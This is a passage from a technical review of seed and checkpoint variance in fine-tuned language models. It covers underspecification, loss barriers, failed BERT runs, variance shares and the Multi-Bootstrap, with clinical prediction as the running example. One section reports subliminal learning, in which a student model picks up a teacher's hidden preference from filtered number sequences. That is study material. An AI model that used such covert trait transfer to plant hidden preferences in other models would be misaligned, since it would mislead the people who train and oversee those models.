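Gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each weight. The gradient is the same for both weights here, so they move by the same amount, which brings their sum toward 1 without changing their difference. With a learning rate of 0.25 and starting weights of (0.8, 0), the sum is 0.2 too low, so the first step adds 0.05 to each weight and gives (0.85, 0.05). The next step adds 0.025 to each, and the weights approach (0.9, 0.1).

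| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction with both features | With only the first | With only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models fit the training notes perfectly and would also score perfectly on any test set in which the features occur together. But for a patient with septic shock whose note does not mention the drug, they predict 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. A million more notes of the same kind would not change this. Training with Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, would not change it either, because Adam also makes equal updates to weights with identical gradients.

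A note with only one of the two features leaves a single solution. If a patient with only the first feature has the outcome, a perfect fit requires *w*₁ = 1, so the only solution is (1, 0). If that patient does not have the outcome, the only solution is (0, 1). Such notes also have to be common enough to affect training. If they make up 1% of the notes with either feature, gradient descent corrects the difference between the weights about 400 times more slowly than their sum, and a run that stops early may keep most of the initial difference.

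Developers can also break the tie by adding a rule. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights and so pulls this model towards (0.5, 0.5). But the records contain no evidence that 0.5 is a better prediction than 0.9 for the patient with only one feature.

The same ambiguity arises in ordinary scientific models. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated early cases. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious, so the data determine only this difference. A β of 0.30 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.10 a day, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. But in the model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

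People inherit many genetic variants together so often that it is hard to determine from the data which one affects a trait. In their genetic example, the researchers used real data to build 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the same groups of variants inherited together. The scores performed about equally well on British test patients, but their performance varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so a score's performance on the British patients was a poor guide to how well it would work on the others.

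### Where the analogy with large networks stops

In the two-feature model, a difference in the starting weights stays exactly the same size. In a network with many layers, the gradient for each weight depends on the other weights, so a starting difference can shrink or grow. Training such a network also changes its features, whereas *x*₁ and *x*₂ are fixed. All the perfect fits of the two-feature model lie on one straight line, so the average of any two is also a perfect fit, but averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

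D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a case between the two, a network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. They proved that, in the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary data. However, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, can roughly triple it while hardly affecting the other's.

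This shows that underspecification can occur in a simple network, and in their experiments the behaviour of full-size language and medical models varied with the seed. Clinical language models may differ because of inseparable pairs of features like septic shock and norepinephrine, but this is still a conjecture. It is plausible because admission notes contain many signs of illness that usually occur together, but van Aken and colleagues did not test it.

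### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A checkpoint supplies the vocabulary, nearly all the starting weights and the internal features that fine-tuning begins with. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this internal structure changes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA on 900 examples of calls to software tools, then listed the 10,000 strongest links between features in an earlier layer and features in a later one. Two features are linked if they are active on the same text. The distances they report imply that a fine-tuned model kept about 9,700 of the checkpoint's 10,000 links, and that two runs with different seeds shared about 9,800.

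Most of the structure was therefore inherited, and changing the seed had more than half the effect of the fine-tuning itself. The runs were still closer to each other than to the checkpoint, so the data had a reproducible effect. These runs lasted only 29 steps, and longer training could change more. The links show only which features are active together and do not explain how the model behaves.

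Subliminal learning gives more direct evidence that the effect of a dataset depends on the starting weights. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

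Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the models have to share. It used versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. Each student had a control trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference.

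| What teacher and student shared | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is measured as the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Sharing a checkpoint with the teacher clearly helps but is not necessary. In a second model family, OLMo, the effect was again strongest with a shared checkpoint, but sharing only the initial weights brought no advantage. The advantage of a shared checkpoint disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of its finished number sequences. Tang and colleagues had to retrain some of the Pythia models because published versions that were supposed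 to have different initial weights had the same ones.

Researchers disagree about what else the effect requires. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA. In one of their experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9% before fine-tuning, 20.8% with an adapter of rank 8 (rank is a measure of the adapter's size), 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by training all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that it does not need LoRA. LoRA is therefore not the general cause, although the adapter's size can change how strong the effect is.

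These experiments show that the same data can change one checkpoint's behaviour a lot and another's hardly at all, even on a subject the data never mention. They do not predict hidden preferences in clinical models, because a hospital's records are not the output of another language model.

### Separate regions with different strategies

One can picture the training error, or loss, as the height of a landscape in which every position is a setting of the weights. Two runs may end in the same valley or in different ones. To find out, researchers mix the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, in varying proportions and measure the loss along the way. The barrier between the models is the largest value of

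L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

for α between 0 and 1. In the two-feature model, the barrier between any two perfect fits is zero.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured barriers between BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses almost the same words. A model that only checks for shared words does well on the ordinary data but fails on a diagnostic set with many pairs like the second.

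The researchers compared the five models that did best on the traps with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but high loss barriers tended to separate the groups, even though the loss was measured on ordinary data without traps. Across all the runs, models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. They found similar clusters in two other language tasks.

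Longer training did not reliably improve the weaker models. On a paraphrase task, some runs near the boundary between clusters moved into the better one, but runs well inside either cluster settled further into it.

Experiments found a link between region and strategy, but this does not prove that the shape of the landscape causes the strategy. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data, so they are not a perfect example of models that score equally but behave differently. Researchers could run the same test on BioBERT and CORe, which share a vocabulary and an origin, to see whether a barrier separates the model that nearly ignores a patient's age from the one that follows it closely. PubMedBERT has a different vocabulary, so mixing its weights with theirs would be meaningless.

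### Small changes early in training

If there are several valleys, a small push at the right moment could determine which one a run enters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025). They copied a network during training, altered one copy very slightly, and then trained both with the same data order and other random choices, so that only the alteration could separate them.

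In a small image-recognition network, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier between the finished models. Changes of the same size had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. Networks can make identical predictions even if their units are in a different order, but realigning the units did not remove the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

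Pre-trained networks were far more stable, which helps explain why most fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint resemble each other. But more pre-training did not always help. Kwok and colleagues took BERT models saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps and fine-tuned each on five tasks, and the fully pre-trained model had the largest barriers on two of them. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems. They speculate that long pre-training can fit a model so closely to its pre-training text that it becomes brittle.

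Earlier changes also led to larger barriers in their fine-tuning experiments. This fits Dodge and colleagues' results, since both sources of chance they varied act from the first updates. The image networks were more stable with larger batches and with a longer warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs from zero. The settings the researchers tried reduced the sensitivity at the start of training but did not remove it.

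### Runs that fail to learn

Some of the spread between runs arises simply because some runs never learn the task. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) counts a run as failed if the model does no better than one that always gives the most common answer. Runs often failed this way when researchers fine-tuned the larger, 24-layer version of BERT on small datasets.

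One cause was a missing line in the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, which start at zero and are therefore too small at first. To compensate, the standard version multiplies step *t* by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. This factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The original BERT code left it out, so early updates were several times too large. On a small dataset, where fine-tuning often takes fewer than 1,000 steps, this affected the whole run. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, trained 50 models without the correction on a yes-or-no task with about 2,500 examples, and 48% of them had accuracies below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread.

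Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients in the lower layers of failed runs had almost vanished, so those layers stopped learning. They also found that the number of training steps affected failures more than the number of examples did, contrary to the common belief that small datasets are themselves the cause. With 1,000 examples and the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. Nearly all of these failures disappeared when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as a full dataset would require, although models trained on fewer examples still scored lower.

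Their recipe restores the correction and makes 20 passes through the data instead of three. The learning rate still peaks at 0.00002, rising during the first 10% of steps and then falling to zero. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 25 seeds, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Task | Usual recipe | Longer training with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
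| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues tested another remedy, resetting the checkpoint's top layers to random values. On a task with 1,000 examples, this raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4% and cut the standard deviation from 4.2 to 0.6 points, so the inherited weights can be a hindrance. Longer training without the reset did about as well, with 67.5% accuracy and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

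Fine-tuning runs still sometimes fail. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, on six language tasks with 10 seeds each. The standard deviation of scores across seeds averaged 11.1 points. They propose that the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples cancel each other out, so the model stops improving. Reducing the contribution of the correctly classified examples cut the average standard deviation to 1.4 points. The explanation is less certain than the remedy, because their detailed comparison of gradients covers only one failed run and one successful run. They expect the problem to be worst when one class dominates a batch, as survivors do in admission notes, but they did not test clinical records.

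LoRA runs can fail too. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) reports that the smallest possible adapter collapsed with some of five seeds when it started from random values, but not when its starting values were chosen more carefully. The learning rate also matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds on detecting unsafe prompts. When the learning rates were fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs of one model scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With better-chosen rates, every LoRA run scored within one percentage point of the median for full fine-tuning.

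Errors in the labels can also lower a fine-tuned model's accuracy, and some models are affected more than others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on a set of reviews, first with correct labels and then with 40% of the labels reversed. The reversed labels lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 94% to 85%, GPT-2's from 91% to 76%, and Qwen2's from 94% to 58%, which is not far above guessing. Diagnosis codes also contain errors, though probably at a far lower rate.

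Van Aken and colleagues' models all had AUROCs above 0.82, so failed optimisation does not explain the differences between them. A better training procedure might not have removed those differences either. When Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 BERT models fine-tuned on one task with various seeds and settings, models with almost the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples.

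## Separating the effect of pre-training from the effect of the seed

Van Aken and colleagues trained only one model from each of their three checkpoints, so nobody knows whether a second BioBERT model would also have nearly ignored the patient's age. To find out, developers have to fine-tune each checkpoint several times with the same data, code and settings but different seeds. If runs from different checkpoints differ more than runs from the same checkpoint, the checkpoint matters. Otherwise, its apparent effect may be due to chance.

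### Designing the experiment

Developers choose a set of pre-trained checkpoints and a set of fine-tuning seeds, then train a model for every combination, which statisticians call a crossed design. Using the same seeds for every checkpoint keeps the training notes in the same order and gives output layers of the same shape the same starting values. The effects the experiment can isolate depend on how the checkpoints differ.

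| Models compared | What the comparison isolates | What can still confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, several fine-tuning seeds | Chance in fine-tuning | Other checkpoints may be more or less sensitive to the seed |
| Same corpus, vocabulary and settings, different pre-training seeds | Chance in pre-training | One seed usually sets both the starting weights and the data order |
| Different corpora, several pre-training seeds for each | Corpus | The corpora may also differ in size |
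| Different vocabularies, several pre-training seeds for each | Vocabulary | Notes split into more tokens lose more text at the length limit |
| Two published checkpoints, such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT | No single cause | Corpus, vocabulary, pre-training seed and training settings all differ |

Fine-tuning settings can also confuse the comparison. A learning rate tuned for one checkpoint may make another perform worse, which would look like an effect of pre-training. Sellam and colleagues found that the best learning rate for their BERT models was 0.00003 after 1 million pre-training steps and 0.00002 after 2 million. Developers can avoid this problem by trying the same number of settings for each checkpoint, choosing the best on the validation set, and then training the final models with new seeds, because the best of many trials is usually partly lucky. They can also use one recipe for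 every checkpoint, which takes less compute, and limit the conclusion to that recipe.

Another common shortcut is to fine-tune each checkpoint only once. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of genetic sequence models, reports the spread over three pre-training runs with one fine-tuning run each. That spread includes random variation from both pre-training and fine-tuning. The study also fine-tuned single checkpoints with three seeds, so readers can estimate the fine-tuning variance and subtract it, but estimates from three runs are rough.

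### Dividing the variance between the two stages

Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the score of run *j* from checkpoint *i*. A simple model of the experiment is

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the effect of the checkpoint, with variance σₐ², and *e*ᵢⱼ is the effect of the fine-tuning seed, with variance σₑ². The checkpoint's share of the variance is σₐ²/(σₐ² + σₑ²).

The invented numbers below show how to estimate it. They give the rise in predicted risk of death, in percentage points, when a program changes the patient in every note from a woman to a man.

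| Checkpoint | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The variance among runs from the same checkpoint, averaged over the three checkpoints, is 0.053, which estimates σₑ². The variance of the three averages is 0.160. This overestimates σₐ², because an average of four runs still varies by chance, with a variance of 0.053/4 = 0.013. Subtracting this chance variance leaves 0.147, so the checkpoint's share of the total variance is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.053), or 73%.

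Many papers publish only an F statistic. With *n* runs per checkpoint, F is *n* times the variance of the averages, divided by the variance within checkpoints. Here it is 4 × 0.160/0.053 = 12. The numerator estimates *n*σₐ² + σₑ², so F is roughly 1 + *n*σₐ²/σₑ². Rearranging gives

share = (F − 1)/(F + *n* − 1),

which is 11/15, or 73% again.

### One checkpoint fine-tuned 100 times

Changing only the fine-tuning seed can produce very different models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

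On ordinary test pairs, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526.

The researchers then used HANS, the diagnostic set on which Juneja and colleagues' two groups of models differed. HANS is a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to differ from the ordinary test set in a way that matters in use. The table shows accuracy on the sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. Guessing would get half of the answers right.

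| Source of the difference in meaning | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run failed on passive verbs, so retraining with another seed would probably not help there. Results on the other four types depended heavily on the seed. Performance was reasonably consistent in the other five main categories of HANS, so a team that tested only those would have missed most of the variation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) adds that dividing the 100 models by their accuracy on these pairs gives essentially the same two groups as the separate regions Juneja and colleagues found.

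All 100 models started from the same pre-trained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pre-training as well would produce even more variation.

### Five checkpoints fine-tuned 20 times each

To test the effect of pre-training directly, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the 340-million-weight version of BERT five times on the same Wikipedia and book text, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task.

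In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are. The 100 models were about equally accurate, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, the researchers had each model score the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two scores shows which gender the model associates with doctors. They repeated this for other professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model that had learned no link between gender and profession would have a correlation near zero. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

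The second task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged from 0.960 to 0.965, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among entirely different types of models. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to its reliance on stereotypes, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns.

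D'Amour and colleagues reported F statistics for stereotype reliance of 9.66 for sentence similarity and 7.91 for pronouns. They did not publish variance shares, so the shares below come from applying the formula above to their F statistics, with *n* = 20.

| Measure | Range over 100 models | F | Calculated share due to pre-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5.66 | 19% |
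| Sentence similarity, stereotype reliance | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronouns, accuracy | 0.960 to 0.965 | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronouns, stereotype reliance | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.91 | 26% |

The calculation assumes that the five checkpoints are a random sample of those the pre-training recipe could produce, and that the runs are independent and equally variable for every checkpoint. It also assumes that F is the usual ratio, which fits the published p-values. The paper's table captions invert the ratio, but the main text states it correctly. D'Amour and colleagues warn that the assumptions of a formal F-test are unlikely to hold.

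Even if they did hold, five checkpoints would be too few for a precise estimate. If the effects also follow a normal distribution, standard 95% intervals run from about 10% to 80% for sentence similarity and from about 8% to 76% for pronouns. The experiment is good evidence that both seeds matter, but it is too small to determine which matters more.

A factor can account for a large share of the variance even when the variance is small. The pre-training seed, for example, accounts for 71% of the variance in pronoun accuracy, but that accuracy varies by only half a percentage point in total. Developers should therefore report the size of the spread together with the share.

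D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the MNLI experiment with all five checkpoints. By the same formula, the pre-training seed accounts for 3% of the variance in accuracy on test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, and 49% on pairs from other kinds of text. It accounts for 16% on HANS and up to 55% on a set with added spelling errors. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a checkpoint that does well on spelling errors may still do badly on misleading word overlap.

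Some of these differences exist before fine-tuning. The researchers tested the five checkpoints on a benchmark that scores both sensible language and stereotypes. The checkpoints' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard differed by less, even though they varied in size, architecture and training data.

### Twenty-five checkpoints from one recipe

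Sellam and colleagues' MultiBERTs are 25 checkpoints of the smaller, 12-layer BERT. They share one pre-training recipe but differ in starting weights and data order. Each took about 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

Changing the pre-training seed as well as the fine-tuning seed made the models disagree more often. Two models from the same checkpoint gave the same answer to 93.6% of MNLI pairs, compared with 90.1% for two models from different checkpoints. On the HANS pairs with misleading words, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%.

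Sellam and colleagues also trained five pronoun models from each checkpoint and measured stereotype reliance much as D'Amour and colleagues had. Accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The checkpoints' five-run average correlations had a spread of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 when the researchers grouped runs in fives at random, regardless of checkpoint.

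If the spreads are standard deviations, these figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from the pre-training seed. The variance of single runs is about 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, and the variance of the checkpoint averages is 0.11² = 0.0121, which leaves very little for the fine-tuning seed. Allowing for rounding, the pre-training seed accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance, far more than the 26% calculated from the earlier pronoun experiment. One likely reason is that this study froze the checkpoint's weights and trained only a small network on top, so the fine-tuning seed had less to change. If a hospital freezes a checkpoint to save computation, the choice of checkpoint may likewise matter more and the fine-tuning seed less.

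Five runs per checkpoint could still give a misleading average, so the researchers trained 25 more pronoun models for each of five checkpoints. Four of the checkpoints gave similar results, but the one from seed 1 differed. Its average correlation was 0.571, compared with 0.368 for seed 0, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). Chance variation in fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers tested this pair after noticing that seed 1 was unusual. A strict correction for the ten possible pairs would raise it to 0.09.

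### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for comparing two training procedures when both the seeds and the test cases are limited samples. Like any bootstrap, it resamples the available data many times and measures how much the result changes. To compare a baseline procedure with a modified one, an analyst follows these steps:

1. Store every model's prediction for every test case.
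2. Draw test cases at random until there are as many as in the original test set. Return each case after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw pre-training seeds in the same way, as many as there are checkpoints.
4. Score the models from each drawn seed on the drawn test cases. If a checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, average their scores.
5. Average the scores over the drawn seeds for each procedure, and record the difference.
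6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times.

The spread of the recorded differences estimates the uncertainty in the measured difference. If the modification is expected to raise the score, the fraction of differences below zero serves as a p-value.

Step 3 depends on how the models are related. If each modified model comes from the same checkpoint as a baseline model, the analyst uses the same drawn seeds for both procedures. This paired comparison cancels much of the variation between checkpoints. If the two sets of checkpoints are unrelated, the analyst draws seeds separately for each procedure but still uses the same test cases. If the baseline has only one checkpoint, as BioBERT does, the analyst can see where its score falls among the others but can't estimate how much scores would vary if its pre-training were repeated with different seeds.

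The researchers used the method to test whether randomly swapping gendered pronouns in pre-training text reduces gender bias. Training each of the 25 checkpoints for another 50,000 steps on such text lowered the average stereotype correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with p = 0.001 in a paired comparison. They also pre-trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models with extra training, but the unpaired comparison gave p = 0.132. Resampling only the test cases would have given p = 0.053, and resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, so an analyst who treated the test set as fixed would have been far too confident.

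In this bias test, the researchers resampled the 60 occupations instead of the 720 sentences about them. Hospitals should similarly resample patients instead of notes if some patients have several notes. The proof covers scores that are averages over test cases, such as accuracy. It does not cover AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, although Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for it too.

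### Pre-training seeds in newer models

Unlike BERT, most current language models learn to predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models of this kind, with ten pre-training seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. It tested the checkpoints on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning them.

Accuracy was generally stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both trained models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. Statistics of the weights could be used to identify the weak runs, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which was too late to save much computation.

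Individual answers were less stable than accuracy. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5. If four answer options are equally popular, two models with this kappa give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poor-quality test sets rather than to real differences between the models. The same caution applies to the stereotype correlations in the BERT studies, which are based on few professions. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for the small number of professions, but it cannot correct badly written test sentences.

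To estimate the variance shares more precisely, Yang and Park (2026, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*) pre-trained 278 small models, identical except for the seed, on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned the models on a new type of question about angles. Each fine-tuning question used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, while the main test questions mixed the two groups. The models' final pre-training losses were within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

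Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of these checkpoints with 14 seeds each and found that the pre-training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. The formula above gives the same figure from their F statistic of 125. But these seven checkpoints ranged from very good to very bad, which inflates the share. A random sample of 43 checkpoints with ten seeds each gave 73.6%. The larger number of checkpoints narrows the 95% interval to roughly 65% to 82%, under the same assumptions as before.

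One of those assumptions fails in the set of seven, because some checkpoints were much more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed than others. Accuracy varied by 3 to 5 percentage points between runs from the two worst checkpoints, and by 17 to 21 points between runs from the three middling ones. Developers should check the spread for each checkpoint separately before pooling the results into one number.

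The researchers also tried to find out what makes a pre-training seed good. They pre-trained a model with every combination of starting weights and data order from ten seeds. A seed's original result had little correlation with how well its starting weights worked with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order worked with other starting weights (0.02). A good result seems to come from a particular combination of the two, although each combination had only one pre-training run.

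Yang and Park acknowledge that their results come mostly from an artificial task. They also fine-tuned the ten Pythia checkpoints at each of two sizes to answer questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned only once, so these ranges combine the effects of pre-training and the fine-tuning seed.

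In these experiments, the pre-training seed accounts for between 16% and about 90% of the variance in behaviour, depending on the task, the behaviour and the fine-tuning method. A hospital therefore cannot apply a figure from one of these studies to its own model.

### Changing the corpus

Of the experiments above, only the test with swapped pronouns changed the pre-training text, by altering the wording of one corpus. Each comparison of seeds used checkpoints pre-trained on the same text, but a hospital choosing between BioBERT and PubMedBERT is comparing models with different corpora and vocabularies. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where language models' cognitive biases come from, fine-tuned each model with three seeds. This measures random variation from fine-tuning, but it cannot separate the effect of a model's pre-training text from that of its pre-training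 seed.

To measure the effect of a corpus, researchers need several checkpoints from each one. With *P* pre-training seeds per corpus and *n* fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, the variance of a corpus's average score is

σₐ²/*P* + σₑ²/(*Pn*).

With only one checkpoint per corpus, *P* is 1, and extra fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term. The difference between BioBERT and PubMedBERT would still include random variation from their two pre-training runs, however many times a hospital fine-tuned the models.

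Several recent studies vary both the corpus and the seed. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web text by pre-training a 400-million-parameter model five times on the output of each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other, so the corpus clearly mattered. But the estimated gap still depended on which runs were compared. It was 0.0140 for the single runs in the main results and 0.0123 for the five-run averages.

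*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) pre-trained models on random samples of text from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two well-known web corpora. The choice of corpus made much less difference in this study.

| Weights (billions) | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Gap | Standard deviation across training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 59.36 | 58.95 | 0.41 | 0.56 and 0.41 |
| 3.33 | 62.91 | 62.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 and 0.09 |

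Drawing a different random sample of documents also changed the results. For the larger model on FineWeb-Edu, it gave a standard deviation of 0.45, five times that from changing the training seed. Two checkpoints trained on the same named corpus may therefore have learned from noticeably different text. Each figure comes from only three seeds.

Estimates of the seed's effect also vary between studies of larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-weight models, even when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores for a 3-billion-weight model differed by only 0.5 points across three seeds, which the study attributes partly to large training batches. The study also tested the effect of training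 on artificial sequences before ordinary text by comparing, for each seed, a model that had this extra stage with one that did not. The gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. They varied less than the scores themselves, which shows the value of comparing models that share a seed.

Pairing sometimes helps less. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) compared two model designs and found that pairing runs by seed reduced the standard deviation of the differences by about 30%. Repeating a run with the same seed changed its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 39.54 to 39.50, so nearly all of the variation came from the seed.

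None of these corpus studies tested models fine-tuned on patient records, so they cannot show how much of the difference between van Aken and colleagues' models came from the pre-training text. A team could test this with the MultiBERTs by training one copy of each of several checkpoints further on biomedical articles and another on clinical notes, then fine-tuning all the copies on the same admission notes. If 50,000 extra steps were enough, as they were for changing gender bias, each copy would need only 2.5% of the 2 million steps used to pre-train a MultiBERT. The two copies of each checkpoint would share the same original seed and vocabulary, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the additional corpus. This design could not test a new vocabulary like PubMedBERT's, which requires pre-training from scratch.

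## How many training runs a comparison needs

A hospital comparing PubMedBERT and BioBERT as starting points has to decide how many times to fine-tune each. The number depends on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the hospital wants to detect. Testing on more patients also helps, but it cannot replace additional runs.

### Error from the test set and spread between runs

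A measured gap between two checkpoints would change with a different sample of test patients, and also with different seeds. If the two effects are independent, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(σₜ² + 2σᵣ²/*n*),

where σₜ is the standard error from the choice of test patients, σᵣ is the standard deviation between runs of one checkpoint, and *n* is the number of runs per checkpoint. Suppose σₜ is 0.004 in AUROC and σᵣ is 0.006. (Both values are invented.)

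| Runs per checkpoint | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094 | ±0.018 |
| 5 | 0.0055 | ±0.011 |
| 20 | 0.0044 | ±0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0.0040 | ±0.008 |

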